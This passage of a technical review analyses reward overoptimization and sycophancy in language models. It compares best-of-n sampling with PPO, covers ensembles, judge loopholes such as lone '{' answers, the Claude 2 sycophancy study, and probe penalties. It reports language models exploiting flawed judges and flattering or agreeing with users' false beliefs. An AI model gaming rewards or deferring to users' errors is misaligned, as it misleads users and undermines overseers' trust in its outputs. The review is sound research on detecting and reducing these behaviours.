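| Best-of-n with the same proxy score (n ≈ 110) | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.20 |

Best-of-n seems to do more harm than PPO when the two are compared at equal KL, but less harm when they are compared at equal proxy score, even though the PPO policy is the same in both comparisons.

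Proxy score is the better measure for tracing faults because both methods optimize it, but policies with the same proxy score can still behave differently. In the earlier example of the user who thinks muscle turns into fat, best-of-2 has an average reward of 1.07 and agrees with the user 16% of the time, while the ideal optimum with the same average reward agrees 29% of the time. A single matched pair of policies is therefore weak evidence. Plotting the unwanted trait against the proxy score over the whole range of each method is safer, though Sharma and colleagues did not do this in the Claude 2 experiment described in the next section.

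The KL penalty raises a similar problem within PPO. Gao and colleagues trained with several penalty coefficients and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL. A stronger penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping early would. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, but not the gold score. Before the gold score peaks, a penalized run would therefore have the same gold score as an unpenalized one at equal KL, but a lower one at equal proxy score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

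If sycophancy falls when an experimenter strengthens the penalty, the penalty may only have reduced the optimization pressure. Stopping an unpenalized run earlier would test that.

### Ensembles under both optimizers

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and asked whether several reward models together are harder to exploit than one. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways:

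- the plain average
- the lowest of the five scores
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the five

Under best-of-n, with a quarter of the training labels flipped, optimizing the plain average still led to overoptimization. The two cautious combinations showed no decline up to n = 12,500, and the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than those of single reward models. Under PPO, the cautious combinations reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating the decline required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

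The same corrected reward was safe under sampling and unsafe under PPO training, but this doesn't establish that PPO was at fault, because the two methods applied very different amounts of optimization. Best-of-n stopped at a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, while PPO runs went as far as 150 nats, which best-of-n would need more than 10⁶⁵ samples to reach. KL is a poor measure of optimization across methods, but a gap this large means PPO could produce responses that no feasible sampling run would contain. All five proxies were trained from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons, so they could easily overrate the same strange responses. Scoring the late PPO responses with each proxy and with the gold model would show whether they did.

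Later work supports the use of ensembles, with some reservations. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score under PPO in another model family. A single reward model with three output heads gave about the same protection as three separate reward models and took less compute to run.

*DMoERM* (2024) used roleplay to compare a reward model built from specialized parts with other ways of combining reward models at equal KL. KL is a sound measure here because each comparison stayed within one optimizer. Past n = 8,000, the new reward model remained stable but the other ensemble methods overoptimized to varying degrees, so the protection that Coste and colleagues found under best-of-n does not extend to every ensemble.

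### Overoptimization without any training

Under best-of-n, if quality falls as n grows, the cause can only be the reward model's scores. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. Similarly, the reward model has often overrated the highest-scoring of many responses.

They propose hedging, either by finding the n at which the true reward peaks and stopping there, or by using soft best-of-n and tuning how strongly it favours high scores. They tested both methods on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses per prompt, using proxy reward models trained as in Coste and colleagues' work. The true reward under ordinary best-of-n peaked and then declined, while tuned soft best-of-n kept it at the peak. The tuning algorithm needs true scores for a sample of responses, which a developer with a suspect reward model lacks.

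Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that, as n grows, the true reward either moves in one direction or has a single turning point. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the responses with the top 0.1% of proxy scores agree with a mistaken user, the next 5% correct the user, the next 30% agree, and the rest correct. If a correction has a true reward of 1 and agreement has 0, the average true reward is 0.70 at n = 1, 0.36 at n = 4, 0.88 at n = 50 and 0.37 at n = 1,000, so it has two turning points. It is reasonable to expect one turning point when the proxy is mostly accurate and fails only at the very top, but experimenters testing for sycophancy should still measure at many values of n.

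Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, modify best-of-n to penalize unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the policy. The network predicts poorly on responses unlike those it was trained on, so they treat its error as a measure of uncertainty and subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's score.

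The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the measure was the share of correct answers on three sets of reasoning problems. The network was trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Selection rule | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus uncertainty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
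| Lowest uncertainty only | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult problems, Yu and colleagues got the best results by ignoring the reward model. The base policy and the pool of responses were the same for every selection rule, so the collapse to 1.7% comes from how the reward model ranked those responses. The collapse took only 512 samples, or 5.2 nats, so severe overoptimization can occur without the policy moving far from where it started.

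### Whether best-of-n predicts what training will exploit

Sampling can reveal a reward model's weaknesses with little compute, so developers would like to know whether reinforcement learning will find the same ones. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested whether overoptimization under best-of-n predicts how well a policy performs after PPO. They ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024 on maths problems with 14 reward models, and fitted Gao and colleagues' curve to the proxy and true scores. They measured overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true one. This measure accounted for more than 70% of the variation in how well policies performed after PPO with the same reward models. However, it takes a lot of compute, at over 500,000 model calls for each reward model, and it predicts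 only how well the policy will perform, not what will go wrong.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found an important exception. Their benchmark mainly tests whether a reward model picks the one right response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model. They then ran PPO on the same model with 17 reward models. Reward models with quite different benchmark scores produced about equally good policies, provided they came from the policy's model family and had been trained on similar prompts. Those that did not meet these conditions often did badly under PPO, even with high benchmark scores.

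A reward model can therefore choose well among 16 ordinary responses from a policy and still train that policy poorly. A best-of-16 policy is 1.8 nats from the base policy, whereas Kim and colleagues went up to 5.9 nats, which may partly explain why they found a closer link with PPO. The mismatched reward models may still be a cause of the failures under PPO.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which flaw training would exploit. They used GRPO to train a small model on maths problems, with a language model as the judge that accepted or rejected each answer. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. Choosing the pattern with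 the highest product gave the right one in all 12, while choosing by the judge's acceptance rate alone gave the right one in six.

In one pair of runs, the judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time and "{" 69% of the time. The starting policy wrote "{" at least three times as often as "Thought process:", and it exploited "{" first.

When the judge only accepts or rejects responses, best-of-n picks at random among the accepted ones, so it returns accepted exploits in proportion to the same product. Sampling from the starting policy should therefore reveal the first exploit.

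Best-of-n on the initial policy does not reveal the exploits that emerge later in training. In four tests by Lyu and colleagues, two patterns competed and the first to win had the lower acceptance rate. In three of these, the other pattern had taken over by step 300. GRPO compares each response with its group, so once one exploit makes up most of the group, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can gain. An experimenter could track this change by repeating best-of-n on policies saved during training. The evidence comes from a single small policy, and the researchers had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning because only 19 of 174,760 natural responses contained any of them.

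The timing of an exploit depends heavily on the training setup. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems with known loopholes, and recorded when at least half of the responses in a run used one. Policies that exploited the loophole more often at the start did not always reach that point sooner. With the same starting policy, changing the order of the problems, the number of responses per problem or the learning rate also changed the timing. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model predicted the typical timing for new setups of a larger model with an error of 11%. Averages of five real runs of each new setup had an error of 24%, because repeated runs varied so much.

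*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GRPO with two related reinforcement learning algorithms, DAPO and RLOO, on the same flawed reward. In models with 2 billion parameters, GRPO exploited the reward much less than the other two, but at 8 billion DAPO had the lowest exploitation rate, 45.5%. Among the smaller models, however, RLOO reached high rewards fastest and GRPO slowest, so GRPO may have looked safer partly because it had optimized less. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the amount of optimization.

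## The Claude 2 study: one reward model, two optimizers and a less sycophantic variant

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a reward model scores sycophantic answers higher. They had language models write questions in which a user gives a short biography, states an opinion, and asks whether the assistant agrees with a claim on that subject. They measured how often policies of different sizes gave the answer that matched the user's opinion, and compared the reward model's scores for the two answers. The reward model tended to score the matching answer higher. However, the largest policies already gave matching answers before any reinforcement learning, and more training steps made little difference. The reward model's bias was therefore not enough to show that it had caused the policies' behaviour.

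The result for untrained policies may not hold for every developer's models. The blogger nostalgebraist put the questions about language research to OpenAI's base models in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023). One of them, davinci, agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no lean. Only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, were clearly sycophantic.

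Questions with two fixed answers also don't test the optimizer, which searches many free-form responses for a high score. Sharma and colleagues studied this search in a paper released in October 2023 and published at the ICLR conference in 2024. They used the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Their original abstract called sycophancy "a general behavior of RLHF models" (models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback). A revised abstract says "AI assistants" instead of "RLHF models", which leaves more room for causes other than RLHF.

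### Three measures of sycophancy

Feedback sycophancy is the tendency to adjust comments on a text to the user's opinion of it. Sharma and colleagues measured it as the percentage of texts for which a favourable remark from the user made the comments more positive, minus the percentage for which an unfavourable remark did so. If these were 85% and 25%, the score would be 60 points. For the sampling experiment, they used 300 arguments that GPT-3.5 had written with deliberate logical errors.

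The subtraction makes this a better test than counting positive comments. A reward model that favoured praise in general would raise both shares, leaving the difference roughly unchanged. If the score rises, the winning responses must depend on the user's opinion. But a reward model that favours emphatic comments could also widen the gap, by picking the most forceful versions of a lean the policy already has.

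Answer sycophancy measures how far a user's guess changes the accuracy of factual answers. The user suggests the correct answer, doubts the correct answer or suggests a wrong one, each time adding "but I'm really not sure". The score is the average change in accuracy compared with the same questions asked without a guess. A wrong suggestion lowered Llama 2's accuracy by 27%, the largest drop among the five assistants. Sharma and colleagues do not explain how they average in the gains in accuracy that follow a correct suggestion. If they averaged signed changes, these gains would cancel part of the loss after a wrong suggestion, even though both show deference to the user.

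Mimicry sycophancy means repeating a user's mistake. The team took 15 famous poems that the assistants could attribute correctly and wrote 300 requests for analysis, each crediting a poem to the wrong poet. In one, the user attributes John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath. A response counts as sycophantic if it names the wrong poet and never names the right one, which a program can check by searching the text. A response that names no poet counts as non-sycophantic, even though it doesn't correct the user's mistake.

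The team also measured how often assistants gave way when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?". Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The team left this behaviour out of the optimization experiments, so the study gives no evidence on whether the reward model encourages it.

### What the preference data rewarded

Before optimizing anything, Sharma and colleagues looked for sycophancy in the human choices that had helped to train the reward model. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then predicted the rater's choice with

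P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ( Σ αᵢφᵢ )

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The value φᵢ is 1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much the feature counts when the others are equal.

This simple model predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs it had not seen, close to the roughly 72% predicted by a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs had the largest effect in the main analysis, and truthfulness also helped. When the team left out a sixth of the data or one of the features, matching the user's beliefs was always among the best predictors, though an authoritative tone was sometimes a better one.

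When a response agrees with a user's false belief, matching the user raises its chance of being preferred and being untrue lowers it. Suppose that, with other features equal, a response that matches the user's belief is preferred 56% of the time and a truthful one 55%. These are log-odds of 0.24 and 0.20, so the agreeing response leads a truthful correction by 0.04 and is preferred 51% of the time. Because the two effects nearly cancel, a reward model fitted to the data would probably favour agreement on some kinds of prompt and correction on others. As with any regression of this kind, one cannot infer the raters' reasons from the weights.

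### The same reward model under two optimizers

Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. For the sampling experiment, Sharma and colleagues drew 32 responses to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained for helpfulness but not harmlessness. They used the reward model to pick the best of n responses for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Feedback sycophancy rose with n, while answer and mimicry sycophancy fell.

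The researchers took the same three measurements during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2 itself. Feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. On the published chart, feedback sycophancy goes from about 20 to 30%.

An appendix adds a second training run, using the 52-billion-parameter helpful-only assistant that Perez and colleagues studied. Anthropic trained it against a different reward model, also with 52 billion parameters, which was trained on some of the same preference data. Feedback and answer sycophancy rose during this run, and mimicry showed no clear trend.

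| Measure | Best-of-n, Claude 2 reward model | Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 reward model | Reinforcement learning, 52B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback sycophancy | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Answer sycophancy | Fell | No rise reported | Rose |
| Mimicry sycophancy | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

The clearest result is for feedback sycophancy, which rose with both optimizers, from different starting policies and with two reward models. Under best-of-n sampling, only the reward model's scores can have caused the rise, so Claude 2's reward model favoured comments that suited the user's taste, at least among Claude 1.3's responses. The simplest explanation for the rise during Claude 2's training is that reinforcement learning optimized for the same preference, but the experiment does not establish how much of the rise that preference explains.

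The fall in answer sycophancy under sampling is harder to interpret, because it could happen even if the reward model does not discourage deference. Suppose a policy answers correctly 60% of the time when the user offers no guess and 40% of the time after a wrong guess, a gap of 20 points. A reward model that always recognizes a correct answer would raise these figures to 97% and 87% at n = 4. The gap would shrink to 10 points because four attempts usually include a correct answer.

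*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separately measures two quantities that such scores combine: how firmly a model holds its answer to a multiple-choice question, and how far a user's suggestion moves the probabilities. The answer changes only if the suggestion moves the probabilities by more than the original answer's lead. Across 13 versions of open models, training after pretraining made this lead about two to twenty times larger. The models then changed their answers less often when a suggestion came with the question, although the suggestion moved the probabilities no less. A falling answer sycophancy score may likewise reflect more accurate or more confident answers, while the user's opinion has as much influence as before.

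### Why mimicry moved in opposite directions

Mimicry fell under best-of-n sampling and rose during Claude 2's training, even though both used the same reward model. The two experiments differed in base policy, prompts and amount of optimization as well as in optimizer, so the results don't establish that the reward model penalized mimicry and reinforcement learning introduced it.

The base policy alone could reverse the result. Suppose the reward model gives 2 points to an analysis that corrects the attribution, 1 point to an analysis that repeats the wrong name, and 0 points to one that names no poet. Two policies each repeat the wrong name 60% of the time:

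| Response | Reward | Policy A | Policy A, best-of-4 | Policy B | Policy B, best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the attribution | 2 | 20% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeats the wrong name | 1 | 60% | 41% | 60% | 97% |
| Names no poet | 0 | 20% | 0.2% | 40% | 3% |

Best-of-4 sampling lowers mimicry for the policy that sometimes corrects the user and raises it for the policy that never does. Someone who tested only the first policy would conclude that the reward model discourages mimicry. Sharma and colleagues sampled from helpful-only Claude 1.3, while reinforcement learning began from the policy that became Claude 2. They do not report how often either policy corrected an attribution.

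The difference in prompts is another possible explanation. During best-of-n sampling, the reward model scored responses to the misattributed poems. During training, it scored responses to the prompts Anthropic had chosen for Claude 2, which probably included few requests with a false attribution. If Claude 2 learned from those prompts to accept the background facts that users mention, and then did the same with the poems, mimicry would rise even if the reward model had no flaws.

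Optimization pressure also differed between the two methods by an unknown amount. Best-of-32 moves a policy at most 2.5 nats of KL divergence from where it started. Sharma and colleagues report neither the KL divergence nor the average reward for the Claude 2 reinforcement learning run, so readers can't match a point in that run to a value of n. A trait can fall under weak pressure and rise under strong pressure from the same reward model, so mimicry under best-of-n sampling might have started to rise beyond n = 32. Even at equal pressure, the two methods would differ because best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, not the size of their scores.

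Finally, the mimicry score can change for reasons that have little to do with deference. If training taught Claude 2 to open with a full description of the poem, including the poet the user named, the score would rise even if the model had previously left the error uncorrected by naming no poet. Counting the responses that name neither poet would reveal this change.

Shapira and colleagues describe the evidence that preference training amplifies sycophancy as mostly observational, and write that it is often unclear whether the reward, the algorithm or an interaction between them is responsible. The mimicry result has this problem. Anthropic could have learned more by running best-of-n on the policy that entered Claude 2's reinforcement learning, with the same 300 requests and the same reward model. A rise in mimicry would have suggested that the reward model was responsible. If mimicry had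 fallen, the choice of base policy could have been ruled out as the explanation, leaving the prompts, the optimization pressure and the training algorithm. The 52B run shows that reinforcement learning does not always increase mimicry, but it used a different policy and reward model, so we can't tell from it which of these mattered for Claude 2.

### Asking the reward model for the truth

Sharma and colleagues also repeated the sampling experiment with only the reward changed, using the same 32 responses and the same reward model weights. They added a short exchange to the start of each dialogue before the reward model scored it. For feedback, the user in this exchange asks for accurate and objective comments and tells the assistant to ignore the user's opinions of the text, and the assistant promises to do so. For factual questions and poems, the user asks for an honest response and tells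 the assistant to ignore any mistakes or misconceptions.

This debiased reward model selected less sycophantic responses on all three measures. At n = 1 the two versions return the same response, so any gap at larger n comes from the difference in their scores. This is the study's best-controlled comparison, and the criticism that the evidence is observational does not apply to it.

The 32 responses included less sycophantic ones, and the same reward model ranked them higher once the dialogue contained a request for the truth. So the original choices were not due to a lack of better responses or to the model being unable to distinguish them. A developer in this position may not need a more capable reward model or more samples to get less sycophantic selections.

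For answers and mimicry, the original reward model reduced sycophancy as n grew, and the debiased version reduced it further. The gap therefore shows that the original penalized sycophancy less than it could have, not that it encouraged it. Feedback was the only case where optimizing the original scores made the policy more sycophantic than it was without selection.

Another objection is that the exchange added in the debiased version changes the user's request, which a reward model for helpfulness is supposed to take into account. Even an ideal reward model might score a blunt critique higher when the user has asked for objectivity than when the user has only mentioned loving the argument. Some of the gap in feedback sycophancy could then reflect reasonable attention to what people want. The objection is weak for factual questions, because someone who asks which country grows the most rice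 wants the right answer with or without the added exchange.

The study ran three of the four possible combinations of reward model and optimizer. It never used the debiased reward model for reinforcement learning, the run that would have been most useful for explaining mimicry. If mimicry had still risen as much during training with the debiased scores, the way the reward model scored responses that repeated the user's mistakes could hardly have been the main cause. If the rise had disappeared, the original scores would have been the cause, even though mimicry fell when they were used for best-of-n sampling.

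### The misconceptions test

In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave the reward model the harder task of telling persuasive falsehoods from corrections. They collected 266 misconceptions, about 75 from the TruthfulQA benchmark, about 50 from a podcast on health myths, and the rest generated with GPT-4. In each dialogue, the user states a misconception as a belief and asks what the assistant thinks. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. Claude 2 put that probability below 1% for 76% of the misconceptions, so roughly the first six levels contain claims it firmly rejected.

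The hardest level includes the beliefs that the sun looks yellow from space and that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous. It also includes the claims that learning music boosts one's thinking and that processed food has made human diets worse, both of which many informed people would defend in some form. The team acknowledges that some items may be factual. Scoring agreement highly is not clearly an error in those cases, so the hardest-level results probably overstate the reward model's failures.

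To produce sycophantic responses, they told the helpful-only model to deceive people persuasively and drew 4,096 responses. They kept the one that scored highest on the reward model that Anthropic had used to train the helpful-only model. They then compared the winner with two kinds of correction:

- **A bare correction**, such as "I don't think that's right." The Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic response higher for 95% of misconceptions.
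- **A correction with an explanation.** The reward model usually scored the correction higher, but at the hardest level the sycophantic response won 45% of the time.

The 95% figure mostly shows that a persuasive paragraph scores better than a single sentence with no reasons, and a reward model that didn't favour agreement might give the same result. The 45% figure is better evidence, because both responses give reasons. But the comparison still favoured the sycophantic paragraph, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the team describes no such selection for the corrections.

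They next tested how well the reward model could select truthful responses from a policy instructed to be sycophantic. They drew 4,096 responses per misconception from the helpful-only model, again with sycophantic instructions, and had Claude 2 judge whether each one refuted the false belief. As n grew, the reward model selected sycophantic responses less often, and a debiased version with a similar request for factual accuracy did somewhat better. For comparison, they used an oracle that picks a truthful response whenever the sample contains one. For the hardest misconceptions, with n = 4,096, about 75% of the responses selected by the Claude 2 reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the oracle.

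The oracle separates two reasons for failure. In about a quarter of the hardest cases, none of the 4,096 responses refuted the belief, so no reward model could have selected one that did. In the other three quarters, a truthful response was available, but the reward model selected one only a third of the time. The final response therefore failed to refute the belief in about 75% of the hardest cases, and without the oracle, one might have blamed the reward model for all of these failures.

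However, the oracle's advantage is probably somewhat inflated, because Claude 2 judged both which response the oracle picked and whether that response counted as truthful. If Claude 2 wrongly marked one sycophantic response in a thousand as a refutation, a batch of 4,096 would contain at least one such error 98% of the time, and the oracle would always choose it. The error rate must have been much lower in the quarter of cases where Claude 2 found no refutation, but it could have been higher in others. Checking the oracle's selections by hand would show how much of the 50-point gap is real.

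This experiment is consistent with the fall in answer sycophancy under ordinary sampling, since optimizing the reward reduced agreement with false beliefs on average in both. But the misconceptions test also showed that the reward model did little to discourage agreement with falsehoods that were plausible and well argued. The crowd-workers had the same weakness, so collecting more judgments of the same kind might not fix the problem.

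### Whether training should have removed the sycophancy

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues infer that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, probably contributed. They also argue that reinforcement learning should have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalized it, but the sycophancy remained.

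The word "strongly" matters in that argument because a reward model can consistently oppose sycophancy and still leave most of it in place. If a policy initially agrees with a false belief half the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.25 points below every correction, the ideal optimum at β = 2 would still agree 38% of the time. Reducing agreement to 5% would require a gap of about 1.5 points, equivalent to raters choosing the correction 81% of the time.

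The argument also assumes that training gave the policy enough relevant practice. If few training prompts contained a user's mistake, or the policy almost never wrote a correction, even a large gap in scores would have had little effect. The study's mimicry result shows that a trained policy's behaviour can be a misleading guide to its reward model. Best-of-n sampling with the reward model reduced mimicry, yet mimicry rose in the policy that Anthropic trained against the same model. The persistence of sycophancy is good evidence against a strong penalty that was applied often in training, but it does not show whether the reward model favours sycophancy, is neutral or mildly opposes it.

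Later work on open models supports the view that much sycophancy predates preference training. Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested already gave weight to a claim placed before the question, and gave more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. The answer sycophancy measure uses hints of this kind, so part of its score at the start of reinforcement learning probably came from pretraining. However, when challenged with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training gave way more often. In the Tülu 3 family, this tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it.

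In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These percentages overstate the earlier stages' contribution on the opinion benchmark, where a model with no lean toward the user scores 50%. OLMo 3 scored 79.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 93.5% at the end of training. Yang and colleagues report the first score as 85% of the final one, but measured from 50%, OLMo 3 had 68% of its final lean after supervised fine-tuning.

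Most of the later increase in agreement in OLMo 3 came after preference training, when a final stage of reinforcement learning added 11.7 points. Yang and colleagues describe this stage as using verifiable rewards. The corresponding stage in Tülu 3 added only 1.5 points, so the effect is not general. Still, reinforcement learning can evidently coincide with a large rise in agreement even when human preferences are not the main source of reward.

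These studies do not directly test a reward model like Claude 2's. The open models' preference stage used direct preference optimization (DPO) or a variant of it, which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The choice of method can affect sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces sycophancy in OLMo 3 to the DPO stage. Imitating only the preferred responses from the same data increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six methods that also used the rejected responses produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. This comparison resembles an optimizer ablation, but imitation also has less information to learn from because it never uses the rejected responses.

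Measuring a policy before reinforcement learning does not fully separate it from preference training either. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models wrote a sizable part of the supervised fine-tuning data for the open models, and those frontier models had already been through preference training. A base policy can therefore inherit sycophancy from another developer's reward model.

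## Best-of-n tests of sycophancy on open reward models

Outsiders cannot run the comparisons missing from the Claude 2 study because Anthropic has not released its reward model, but other developers have released theirs. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman repeated the best-of-n test on two of these open models. For one of them, they could also examine a policy trained on that model's scores.

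### Two reward models with opposite effects

They applied the feedback sycophancy measure of Sharma and colleagues to OpenChat-3.5's comments on poems, again with GPT-4 as the judge, and called the score the positivity gap. It is 0 if the user's opinion makes no difference and 100 points if the comments always follow it.

Papadatos and Freedman then used best-of-n sampling with n up to 32. With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on both human and AI preferences, the gap grew with n on 300 poems. With Starling-RM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on AI preferences, the gap clearly shrank on 100 poems.

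The Starling result is compatible with the finding of Sharma and colleagues, although Papadatos and Freedman present the two as contradictory. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model from Anthropic, and a reward model trained on different preferences can have a different bias. Explaining why Starling-RM differs from UltraRM is harder, and Papadatos and Freedman suggest two reasons.

One is the training data. Starling-RM learned from Nectar, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes as sets of seven responses per prompt, ranked by GPT-4, so human raters' preference for agreement could not enter directly. However, GPT-4 is somewhat sycophantic, and it also supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, the AI-labelled part of UltraRM's data. Those ratings covered honesty and truthfulness as well as helpfulness, yet UltraRM still increased flattery.

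The other suggestion is that Starling-RM is too small to have learned a preference for sycophancy that competes with truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues later found that a reward model with 0.4 billion parameters favoured agreement about as often as one with 7 billion. That counts against the size explanation, although they tested factual questions rather than poems.

A third possibility is that Starling-RM selects for something unrelated to the user's opinion. Zhu, Frick and colleagues warn in *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, the description published with the model, that it probably favours longer responses and certain formats. Long comments on a poem may cover its strengths and weaknesses whatever the user thinks of it. Selecting them would shrink the gap between comments on liked and disliked poems, even if Starling-RM gave a small bonus for matching the user. Repeating the test with comments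 of similar length would help check this.

The judge also adds some uncertainty. In a trial on 20 poems, GPT-4 changed its verdict 17.5% of the time when the two comments swapped places. Asking it to reason step by step first raised the rate to 27.5%. Papadatos and Freedman therefore ran every comparison in both orders, without the reasoning step, and averaged the verdicts. A verdict that depends on the order counts as a tie, which pulls the gap toward zero. If a larger n makes the selected comments harder to tell apart, part of the decline under Starling-RM could come from ties.

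### The Starling disagreement

Starling-LM is a policy trained from OpenChat-3.5 with Starling-RM as the reward model. Papadatos and Freedman found that Starling-LM flattered slightly more than OpenChat-3.5 on 100 poems. If Starling-RM discourages flattery, one would expect Starling-LM to flatter less.

This difference is easier to attribute to the optimizers than the mimicry result for Claude 2, because both optimizers started from the same policy and used the same reward model.

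The reinforcement learning algorithm was not PPO. Zhu, Frick and colleagues, in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, state that they used advantage-induced policy alignment (APA). Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, introduced this algorithm as a more stable alternative to PPO. For each token, APA minimizes

( log π − log π₀ − βA )²

where π is the token's current probability, π₀ is its probability under the base policy, A is its advantage, and a larger β means more optimization pressure. The loss is zero when π equals π₀ × e^(βA), so a token with βA = 1 moves toward 2.7 times its original probability. APA thus aims for an exponentially reweighted base policy, much like the ideal optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, Zhu and colleagues found that APA moved the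 policy about as far in KL as PPO did, with fewer sudden drops in performance. The Starling result is evidence about APA, and a PPO run on the same reward might have turned out differently.

The comparison's main weakness is its small sample of 100 poems. With shares like Starling-LM's 70% for liked poems and 7% for disliked ones, that sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10 points either side of the gap. Two models' gaps would have to differ by about 15 points to be clearly distinguishable, or somewhat less because both models commented on the same poems. The intervals for OpenChat-3.5 and Starling-LM overlap, and Papadatos and Freedman call the difference marginal. The data are consistent with no effect of training on sycophancy. The remaining disagreement is that sampling clearly reduced the gap and training did not.

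Two other differences could account for that. As with Claude 2, the training prompts differed from the test prompts, and they probably included few poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. If Starling-RM penalizes flattery mainly in comments on poems, the policy would have had little chance to learn from the penalty.

The comparison also does not match the amount of optimization. Training raised the policy's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10, from 7.81 to 8.09. Neither the model's developers nor Papadatos and Freedman report the trained policy's KL divergence from OpenChat-3.5 or its average reward, so the equivalent n is unknown.

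Since all three models are public, an experimenter could fill part of this gap without training anything. Scoring Starling-LM's comments with Starling-RM would show which value of n gives the same average reward. It would also show how the most flattering comments score. High scores would suggest that the reward model is the cause, while low scores would make the training prompts or the algorithm more likely.

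### Penalizing sycophancy inside the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman also tried to correct the reward. A reward model computes many internal values, called activations, before it produces a score, and these may indicate that a response is sycophantic even if the score does not penalize it. They trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and returns a sycophancy score S. Positive values of S indicate sycophancy. They then replaced the original reward R with a surrogate:

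surrogate reward = R − λS

The team trained the probe on 398 labelled examples. A hundred were questions about opinions, where the sycophantic answer agrees with the user. A probe trained only on such questions would penalize all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round, so the team added 100 questions about whether a film review was positive or negative. For these, they labelled agreement as sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong. The other examples were open-ended answers and comments on poems. The probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. It also gave higher scores to sycophantic answers about politics, a subject absent from its training data.

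To set λ, Papadatos and Freedman generated 32 comments on each of a set of poems, with no opinion from the user, and measured how much R and S varied among them. They chose λ so that the standard deviation of λS was, on average, 0.75 times that of R. For example, if R had a standard deviation of 2 and S had one of 3, λ would be 0.5. If R and S are uncorrelated and roughly normally distributed, best-of-n selection on the surrogate increases R by about 20% less than selection on R alone. They left the trade-off between control and performance to future work.

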